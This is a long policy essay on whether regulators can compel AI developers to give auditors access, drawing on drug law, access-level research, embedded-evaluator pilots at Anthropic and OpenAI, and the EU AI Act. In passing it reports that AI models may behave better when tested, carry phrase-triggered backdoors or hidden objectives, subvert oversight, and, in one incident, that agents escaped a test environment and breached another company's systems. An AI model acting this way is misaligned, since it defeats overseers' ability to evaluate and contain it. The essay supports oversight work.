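Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, wants to turn every auditor away, and its lawyers look to medicine for a precedent. Their argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can force a company to supply an investigational drug.
2. Giving an auditor access to an AI model is similar, in the ways that matter, to supplying an investigational drug.
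3. So nobody can force a developer to give an auditor access, or at least nobody should.

The argument has some intuitive appeal. A man dying of liver cancer seems to have a stronger claim to a company's investigational drug than a safety auditor has to a developer's model, yet the law doesn't require the company to give him the drug.

Whether anyone can compel access to a model depends on what legislators have enacted for AI, not on drug law. The FDA cannot order a company to supply an investigational drug to a patient because Congress never gave it that power, but the EU has given the Commission the power to order access to models. Using the drug rule to argue that nobody should compel access assumes that lawmakers had good reasons to let drug companies refuse, and that those reasons also apply to AI developers.

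The first step is true of patients, except the few who hold a clear promise, like the participants in *Dahl*, but it is false of regulators. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a sponsor that runs certain studies of how the body absorbs a drug to keep reserve samples and release them to the FDA on request. A company that applies to sell a drug may also have to send samples. Tarn's lawyers can therefore say only that nobody can force a company to supply a *patient*, so their argument depends on whether an auditor is enough like a patient.

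### Why an auditor is not much like a patient

Most of the good reasons for letting drug companies refuse patients don't apply to AI audits, because audits have a different purpose. Expanded access is meant to treat a patient, while an audit checks whether a model is dangerous or its developer is breaking the rules, usually for the benefit of people other than the auditor.

Requiring companies to supply investigational drugs to patients could slow clinical trials and delay evidence on whether the drugs work. An audit produces evidence on whether a model is safe, so lawmakers who want to protect drug testing have, if anything, a reason to want auditors to test models.

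The concern about limited supply doesn't apply well to AI models either, because an audit doesn't use up the model. Audits do take computing power and engineers' time, which would be a noticeable burden for a small developer. Another difference is that a phase 2 drug given to a patient will probably never be approved, whereas an audit provides useful information even if it finds no problem.

The dying man has a greater need than the auditor, but the law still leaves the decision to the company, largely for reasons that have little to do with audits.

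The comparison does fit the institute researcher who asked Tarn for its weights. Drug law wouldn't help someone in her position. Only government-designated officers have the FDA's inspection powers, so a university pharmacologist who suspects that a drug is dangerous can't use them to demand the sponsor's files.

| | Patient | Drug regulator | AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Treatment | Protecting trial participants and the public | Finding out whether a model is dangerous or its developer breaks the rules |
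| Recipient | One sick person, through a doctor | Government officials | Officials, experts they appoint, hired firms or researchers |
| What the company hands over | Doses of the drug | Records, data, entry to its sites and sometimes samples | Anything from records to model weights |
| Result of refusal | Usually nothing | A halted trial, a legal violation or no approval | A fine, a lawsuit or nothing, depending on who asks |

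### What a drug company owes its regulator

The FDA's oversight of drug companies is a closer counterpart to an audit. If Tarn had developed the liver-cancer drug instead of a frontier model, it could refuse the oncologist, but it would have to meet many FDA requirements, starting before the first volunteer took a dose.

Tarn would have to submit its IND and wait up to 30 days before testing the drug on people. If the IND lacked the information needed to assess the risks, the FDA could block the trial with a clinical hold, so Tarn would gain nothing by withholding that information. The FDA can also halt a trial already under way, though it first tries to settle the problem with the company unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can order the halt by telephone and take up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. Tarn could not resume the trial until the agency agreed.

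Once the trial was running, Tarn would have to report potential serious risks within 15 calendar days of deciding that the information qualified. For an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug might have caused, the deadline would be seven days after Tarn first heard of it. Tarn would also have to report significant risks that emerged outside its own trial, from animal tests, laboratory work and other people's studies. If the FDA asked for more data about a report, Tarn would have to provide it within 15 days.

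FDA officers could also ask, at reasonable times, to see, copy and verify any records of the trial. If Tarn withheld a required report or left out material information, the agency could propose to terminate the IND. Termination would end every trial under it. Tarn would normally have 30 days to respond and could ask for a hearing. If the FDA saw an immediate and substantial danger to health, it could terminate the IND first and hold the hearing afterwards.

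Section 374 of title 21 of the US Code also lets inspectors enter any establishment where a company makes or holds drugs. They can examine records, processes, controls and facilities that bear on whether the company has broken the law, but not financial or pricing data. Congress clarified in December 2022 that inspectors may also enter sites connected with studies and get access to the electronic systems that hold or analyse the results. An AI auditor who asks to see a developer's internal testing systems is making a rather similar request.

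A company that refuses all this commits a prohibited act under section 331, also on govinfo. It can also lose the right to sell the drug. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) explains that since 2012 the law has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner of the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection. Nobody may ship an adulterated drug across state lines, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

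The closest equivalent to handing over a model comes later, when the company applies to sell the drug. Under the regulations on marketing applications in the eCFR, the company must, on request, send four representative samples, each large enough for the FDA to run every specified test three times. These generally go to two or more FDA laboratories. The application must also contain data on each patient in the main trials, and individual report forms for every patient who died during a study or dropped out because of an adverse event. If the FDA asks for more data and the company takes more than 30 days to supply them, the agency may extend its review.

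EU regulators have comparable powers over trials. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires member states to appoint inspectors. *Inspection Procedures*, a chapter of the detailed rules under that regulation, lets inspectors enter sites, copy records, photograph equipment and question staff. They can also contact trial participants directly, for example if they suspect that participants were not properly informed about the trial. Member states may send outside experts with the inspectors, much as the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate an AI model. If a trial no longer meets the regulation's requirements, a member state can revoke its authorisation. National law sets the penalties, but the regulation requires them to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

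American law on medical devices has a counterpart to the private audit firm. Section 374 requires the FDA to accredit independent organisations to inspect factories that make moderate-risk and high-risk devices. An eligible manufacturer may choose its inspector from the FDA's list, but it is still subject to inspection. The inspector may not have a financial affiliation with a manufacturer and must keep what it learns confidential, except from the FDA, which audits the inspectors. Lawmakers could copy much of this for private AI audits, particularly the government list, because a company that can hire any auditor may choose the least demanding one.

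All these powers come from statutes and regulations on drugs and devices, so they give nobody a right to inspect an AI model. Legislators would have to enact an equivalent for AI. Drug law is a strong precedent for giving compliance auditors records, staff interviews and entry to the premises, but a weaker one for giving evaluators a model's weights to run new experiments. This is because the FDA uses its samples to check whether the drug meets its chemical specifications, and relies mainly on the company's own trials to judge whether the drug harms people.

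### What developers can fairly take from the comparison

The comparison identifies some real problems. Drug companies and AI developers may both have to show outsiders an unfinished product, with faults they might have fixed before release. A drug company fears a lawsuit from a patient it has harmed, and a developer may fear that a critical audit report will be used as evidence in court. Both may have only a few people who understand the product well enough to answer questions about it, and both have secrets that a competitor would pay for.

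Drug law deals with these problems by limiting how regulators use their access. Inspections must take place at reasonable times and within reasonable limits, which gives some protection to a company with few staff. A safety report does not count as an admission that the drug caused harm. The law also prohibits revealing a trade secret learned during an inspection. Tarn could reasonably ask for similar protections, but the need for them is a poor argument for keeping inspectors out altogether.

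Some differences between drugs and models strengthen the developer's position. The harm from a stolen box of an investigational drug is limited by the number of doses in it, but a thief can copy a model's weights endlessly, and the developer can't recall them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that failed drugs mostly sit on the shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and use them, while little besides intellectual property law and cybersecurity stops people from misusing a dangerous algorithm. A hack of an auditor's laptop could therefore do more harm than the audit prevents. This is a good reason to make auditors work on the developer's secure machines, just as drug inspectors go to the factory, but a less convincing reason to refuse them access.

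A drug also stays the same molecule during testing. Developers and their customers can train a model further or connect it to new software, and Carpenter and Ezell note that either change can alter its risks. People may learn little from an audit finished in March about the version on sale in June. Tarn could fairly object that it would face repeated audits, while a drug company sends one set of samples. An auditor would reply that the model needs more checking because it keeps changing.

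Safety tests for drugs are also better established than those for AI. Doctors know how to measure liver damage and what it can lead to. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell found no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI, and they warned that a model might behave better during a test than in use. If nobody agrees on what an auditor should look for, a developer can't easily tell when an audit has gone far enough.

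Other differences favour giving auditors access. A patient who takes an investigational drug accepts the risk himself, after reading a consent form. If a frontier model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims may never have used the model. Everyday harms raise a similar problem. According to the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people who don't know about it and can't do much if it goes wrong.

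Drug trials also involve many people outside the company. Doctors give the drug, hospitals keep records, ethics boards review the plan, and outside statisticians often help design and analyse the study. But an AI developer can train and test a model with its own staff, on computers that nobody else sees. The AI Now Institute observes that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers have provided a second check when drug regulators were not rigorous enough, and that AI has few equivalents. An outside auditor would therefore add more to the oversight of AI than one extra inspector adds to that of a hospital trial.

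Finally, many of the models that auditors want to examine, including Tarn's, are already on sale. It is fairer to compare these with approved drugs, whose makers have had to show the regulator their data. Only a model that Tarn has not yet released is comparable to an investigational drug, and even then Tarn is more like a sponsor dealing with the FDA than one answering a patient.

### Should AI have its own FDA?

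Drug regulators get most of this information because they control entry to the market. The main US drug statute (*P.L. 75–717*, 1938, Social Security Administration copy) bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. A company that withholds its trial data therefore can't sell the drug across the American market.

Carpenter and Ezell call this system approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that the two powers strengthen each other. Companies test more because the regulator sets a higher bar for launching a drug than they would. A company developing several drugs also has a reason to behave well with the current one, since it will need the agency's approval again.

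Some evidence suggests that this leverage weakens once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 post-approval studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%, and had submitted another eight studies for review. Some studies take longer than five years, so the low figure doesn't prove that the companies delayed them. But a company waiting for approval has a much stronger reason to finish its studies than one that already has it.

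In 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, proposed an FDA-like regime for AI to Congress. Carpenter and Ezell doubted it would work. They argued that drug regulation relies on conditions that AI did not yet meet: a clearly defined product, a manageable number of known companies, good tests, and a way to notice when someone develops or tests a product in secret. They thought the two greatest obstacles were enforcing the rules and, perhaps most important, the lack of well-defined risks to measure. But they stressed that they were not calling it impossible. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of data centres might notice an unreported one, and drug regulation itself had taken most of a century to develop.

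Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators learn from lighter rules first, such as reporting requirements, and improve the tests along the way. The US did something like this with drugs. A 1906 law let officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but the government did not review drugs before sale until the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove their drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell admit that with AI, the worst harms might come before regulators have learned enough, and some might be hard to reverse.

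The AI Now Institute focused more on what the FDA makes companies disclose. It concluded that regulators should ask what AI systems are good for as well as how they fail, since they need evidence of both to weigh benefits against harms. Benefits are harder to assess for AI than for drugs, because the makers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific claims that a regulator could test. The Institute also argued that requiring developers to document their work would make outside audits more effective and help enforcement agencies investigate later. It acknowledged that this would make development slower and more expensive, and that start-ups might be reluctant to share information about unfinished products.

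In the spring of 2026, Trump administration officials were considering a formal government role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Some wanted the government to get first access to the models but no power to block their release. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) recounts that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of vetting models "just like an FDA drug". The comparison soon became a standard label for the plan, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed as a possible "FDA for AI" in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*. But the executive order that Trump signed in June made the review voluntary and expressly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

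Just Security regretted this. It accepted that the FDA is an imperfect model for AI in general, but argued that binding review could work for cybersecurity, where tests are more objective because a model either finds and exploits a software flaw or it doesn't. This partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's objection that AI lacks good measures of risk, though only for one kind of harm. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, went further and called for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models for more than cybersecurity, as with medicines, cars and nuclear technology. He also noted that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, had a budget of $15 million, too little to assess them systematically. A legal power to examine every model would be of limited use to an agency without the money to do so.

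Opponents worry about how a government would use a veto. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies that the administration disliked. That risk seems real for products that generate text and images about politics. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay from 2026, argues that drug-style approval of such tools would resemble a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Yet the Cato Institute also criticised the existing federal approach for lacking a clear public standard of what makes a model dangerous.

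These objections are mostly about giving the government power to stop a release, and they have less force against a power to inspect models. Carpenter and Ezell themselves point out that the law can require testing, audits or disclosure without requiring approval. A regulator could examine Tarn's weights and publish what it found while Tarn kept selling the model. But if the regulator couldn't keep the model off the market, it would need some other penalty large enough to make Tarn give it access.

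## How much access do auditors need, and how much do developers give voluntarily?

A law that requires "access" to a model without saying how much could give an auditor little more than a customer's account. How much access an auditor needs depends on what she is trying to find out. Some developers have begun to give selected auditors far more access than customers get, but the developers largely set the terms.

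### From a customer's account to the company's files

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Tarn's model could help someone make a biological weapon. With only the public API, she can ask the model for help and see what an ordinary customer would get. If it refuses, she can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or Tarn's safety measures are blocking the answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on how fast customers can send queries may also leave her with too few answers for reliable statistics. And the public API covers only models already on sale, so customers already have access to any dangerous ability she finds.

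Even with this little access, an auditor who gets the model to explain a dangerous step correctly has shown that it can. If she fails, that is only weak evidence that the model can't, because a cleverer attempt might have worked. Deeper access helps mainly by making a failure stronger evidence.

Tarn could go further and give her a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, and switch off the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. If this version can't help her either, it probably lacks the knowledge. But she can try only a tiny fraction of possible questions, and her results depend on how well she asks them. This kind of testing has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase would pass unless she happened to type that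 phrase.

API testing can also fall short when the model is too capable for the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, so the tests could not measure the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

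Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often don't see the raw version. An auditor with access to it can look for signs that the model withheld a correct answer or identified the task as a possible test, though the written reasoning may not include everything that shaped the answer. Tests also can't fully reproduce how the model behaves when Tarn's own staff use it. Tarn's internal logs would let her see that behavior, but only as far as Tarn recorded it.

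Fine-tuning means training a model further, here on examples the auditor chooses. It can bring out abilities that the model doesn't show in conversation, so it gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do. That estimate matters most if Tarn's customers can fine-tune the model too. Fine-tuning doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, and if the auditor's examples teach it something new, her results partly reflect that training rather than what the model could already do.

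With the weights and internal states, the auditor could watch the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer and alter them to see what changes. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning misses. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not. The auditor can run her tools through a special API while the weights stay on Tarn's servers.

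Even if the auditor understood the weights completely, she wouldn't know what Tarn does with the model. She also needs access to staff and records to learn whether Tarn ran the tests it reported, how hard it tried to make the model fail, and who overruled any warnings. If Tarn's tests were weak, she can't establish from these sources that the model is safe.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what private records add. METR read an unpublished version of the report and other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only API access would have struggled to reach the second conclusion.

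A developer can share information about a model without giving access to the model itself, or the reverse. Charnock and colleagues therefore assess model access, information and time separately. Time is often the most restrictive of the three. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025, whereas the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat tests that went wrong.

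### How much difference more access makes

Casper and colleagues set out the general case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers, without seeing anything inside the model. Building on that work, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
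- AL2 adds fine-tuning, a limited view of internal states and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability.
- AL3 gives full access to internal states and comprehensive information. It might suit an exceptionally large advance, or a case where the decision to release the model depends on the result.

Charnock and colleagues drew these levels from published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They didn't run an experiment, so their work doesn't show how much an audit improves from one level to the next.

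Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of access in November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how deep into a model the probe had access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. The probe first received only the model's answer, then its raw scores or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers one by one, starting nearest the output.

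For each combination of resources *r*, they recorded *P(r)*, the best score any of their probe designs achieved. They could then look for combinations with the same score. If deep access with few queries scores as well as shallow access with many, an auditor can trade one for the other.

| What the probe had to find out | Models audited | Queries | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
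| Whether the developer reported the model's real response or its response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Whether a language model's reply was a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first step into the hidden layers, with little gain from going deeper |

The second task is the most relevant to compelled access, because a developer forced to open its model has more reason to cheat. Suppose a bank uses one of Tarn's models to screen loan applications. Tarn could hide a pattern of discrimination by sending the auditor the model's response to a different applicant. Letting the auditor run more queries would be a poor substitute for seeing inside the model, since Tarn could falsify those responses too.

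Deeper access did not always improve the results when the lie-detecting probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, but larger probes still did better. So Tarn could reasonably offer an auditor checking for bias more queries instead of the weights, provided she has no reason to suspect the answers are fake.

Writing these trade-offs into law as they stand would be a mistake. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, far simpler than a frontier model, and none tested for a dangerous ability such as helping to make a weapon. A better auditing method might also achieve more with the same resources.

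Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. These are distinct from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of practice in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived her about anything important.

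Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and think the leading developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If a law had required auditors to certify that Tarn had not deceived them, no auditor could therefore have complied, however much access Tarn gave.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

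In September 2026, Dario Amodei offered to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to do the same at his company, with roughly the access an employee has. The two companies have carried out these promises differently.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions, which it describes as narrow. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

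From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They put in the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

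METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The agreement let it redact any non-public information, which seems broad. METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check most of the best evidence.

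OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a defined task. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI selected the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

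Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it and approves each member of the team. OpenAI pays for computing power but does not pay Transluce or its staff. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

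The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access to assess risks | Whether models subvert oversight, in four defined areas | Selected internal alignment tests |
| Duration | Promised as ongoing; the first report under it covered 11 weeks' work | Four months | Six weeks, with a broader follow-up intended for early 2027 |
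| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | METR published a week after finishing its work | OpenAI may ask for a delay | OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Right to publish | Yes, and METR may say how redactions affected its findings | Two reports, but OpenAI must attest to what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently | Yes, except for results on internal-only models |

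Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. He also thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which called for less than Altman had promised.

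The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most serious restriction. If Transluce found a problem in a model that OpenAI's staff use every day, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The safety committee would learn of it, but that committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

### The dispute over what auditors may publish

When the companies negotiated some of these terms, they faced pressure both to give evaluators independence and to protect their own secrets. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators working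 inside their offices might carry secrets to competitors.

The account relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. One of them said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from its newer evaluators. The terms published since then make the account broadly believable, because they give the companies considerable power over what is published.

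A third person told Reuters that the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with the information that matters for judging risk. In its work at Anthropic, for example, METR wanted to know how quickly the company's research was speeding up and why, which is also what a rival would most like to know. A promise to remove trade secrets but keep safety findings doesn't resolve such a case, because the same evidence can be both.

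Having employees watch the evaluators is a reasonable way to stop them from copying files, but it could ruin an interview with an engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning. Barring individuals from working inside two companies at once would also strain evaluation organizations with few staff. METR, which has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, might need two separate teams.

### Should access stay voluntary?

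Voluntary access has moved quickly. Anthropic had METR staff working with employee-like access about a month after Amodei's promise, while Illinois's audit duty does not begin until 2028. Companies and evaluators can also try out an arrangement and change it, as OpenAI and Transluce plan to do, without waiting for a legislature.

A company that has invited an auditor may also be more helpful than one that is obeying an order. Its engineers can point out unexplained results that the auditor would not have known to ask about. If the law required access, Tarn's lawyers might tell staff to answer only the questions they were asked. This is a real drawback of compulsion, but auditors who rely on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

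Security is a better argument for choosing auditors carefully than for leaving the choice entirely to developers. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and one who works for several companies could accidentally pass on what she has learned. Evaluators can reduce this risk. One evaluator's policy, *How we protect confidential information* (2026), sorts information into six levels. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Charnock and colleagues list other precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically and records of every file an auditor opens. All of these precautions would work just as well if the law required developers to give auditors access.

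The main weakness of voluntary access is that the developer chooses what the auditor sees. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the only outside investigation of the breach, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. This was much better than no investigation, but the researchers could not pursue every lead.

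The timing of an audit can limit it just as much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Still, a model can do harm inside a company before any customer uses it, and an audit just before release would come too late to prevent that.

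A developer can also end voluntary access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A contract might give METR a claim for damages, but it would not stop Anthropic from declining to renew. A developer is most likely to end access when auditors are about to report a finding that would cost it money.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Developers do not pay METR, which removes one source of influence, but METR still needs them to invite it back.

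An evaluator that depends on developers for voluntary access can still criticize them publicly, at least when it has a reputation to protect. METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and it told readers about the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

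But these examples all come from companies that agreed to take part. Tarn has decided to give outsiders only a customer's account, and the access that Anthropic or OpenAI gives voluntarily does not help an auditor whom Tarn turns away. A legal duty to give access is most useful for developers like Tarn, and it need not stop others from offering more than the law requires. The strongest case for waiting is that a badly drafted duty could set a low standard that developers would then treat as sufficient.

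### What a legal duty would have to specify

A law that told Tarn to give auditors "appropriate access" would leave most of these disputes for Tarn's lawyers to reopen. To avoid that, the law or the regulations under it would have to settle at least the following:

1. What the audit is meant to find out. An auditor measuring bias may need mostly queries, while one looking for falsified answers needs to see inside the model.
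2. Which models it covers, and at what stage. A duty limited to models on sale would miss internal-only models and earlier versions from training.
3. What the developer must open. The law should say whether this includes a version without safety filters, raw reasoning, logs, fine-tuning, internal states, records and interviews with staff. It should also say who decides when the auditor asks for more.
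4. How much time, computing power and how many queries the auditor gets. Tarn could otherwise grant full access to the weights for two days and leave her no time to use it.
5. Who chooses and pays the auditor, and which ties disqualify her. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction.
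6. Where the auditor works and what the developer may watch. Tarn could keep its weights on its own machines and log what leaves the building, but it should not have someone sit in on confidential interviews.
7. What the developer may redact, and who settles disagreements. If the developer has the last word, a regulator should at least receive the full report, as OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's.
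8. When the auditor may publish, and how long the developer may delay her. A short delay gives the developer time to repair a security flaw, but an open-ended one could outlast the model.
9. When the developer needs a new audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should lapse when the facts behind them change, and that a major release or a serious incident should prompt a fresh review.
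10. What happens if the developer gives only part of the access. There should be a penalty for withholding materials as well as for refusing an audit, and the auditor should be free to report what she asked for and didn't get, as Transluce plans to do.

Legislators could leave the technical details to a regulator that can revise them, because methods of examining a model change quickly and a list of tools in the statute could be out of date before the first audit. The right of access, the limits on redaction and the penalty for refusal are harder to leave to regulations, because a developer like Tarn would have most reason to challenge them in court.

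## What can the European Union compel AI developers to open?

The European Commission can order a developer to open almost any part of a general-purpose AI model, including the weights. No other public body in the EU has that power over such models, and the Commission gained it on 2 August 2026. The Commission seems not to have used this power yet, since no access decision had become public by early December. So far it has sent developers requests for information, using the mildest of the four powers the AI Act gives it.

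### From documents to fines

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*). Tarn's lawyers could reply on its behalf, but Tarn would be responsible for their mistakes. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

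Article 92 lets the AI Office request access to a model. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds. Either the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient to check compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A systemic-risk investigation typically follows an alert from the scientific panel, but the Office can start one without an alert, because the European Commission's text of the article introduces these alerts with the words "in particular". Before requesting access, the Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

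Article 93 lets the Commission request changes. A developer may have to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission can also close the matter by making the developer's commitments binding, much as it does with companies under competition law.

Under the article, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A developer that blocked the evaluation could try to avoid these measures by arguing that the condition was not met. But the condition does not apply to withdrawing the model, so the Commission could still request that harsher measure.

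Article 101 governs the fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for refusing access and for breaking the Act's other rules on these models. A developer that refuses access to hide a violation therefore risks as large a fine as for the violation itself, though not clearly a larger one. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer has made. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's text of the article.

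### Which models the Commission can reach

According to the European Commission's guidance, the rules apply to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or images and its training took more than 10^23 computing operations, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold for a frontier model. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk, for example because of their abilities or number of users.

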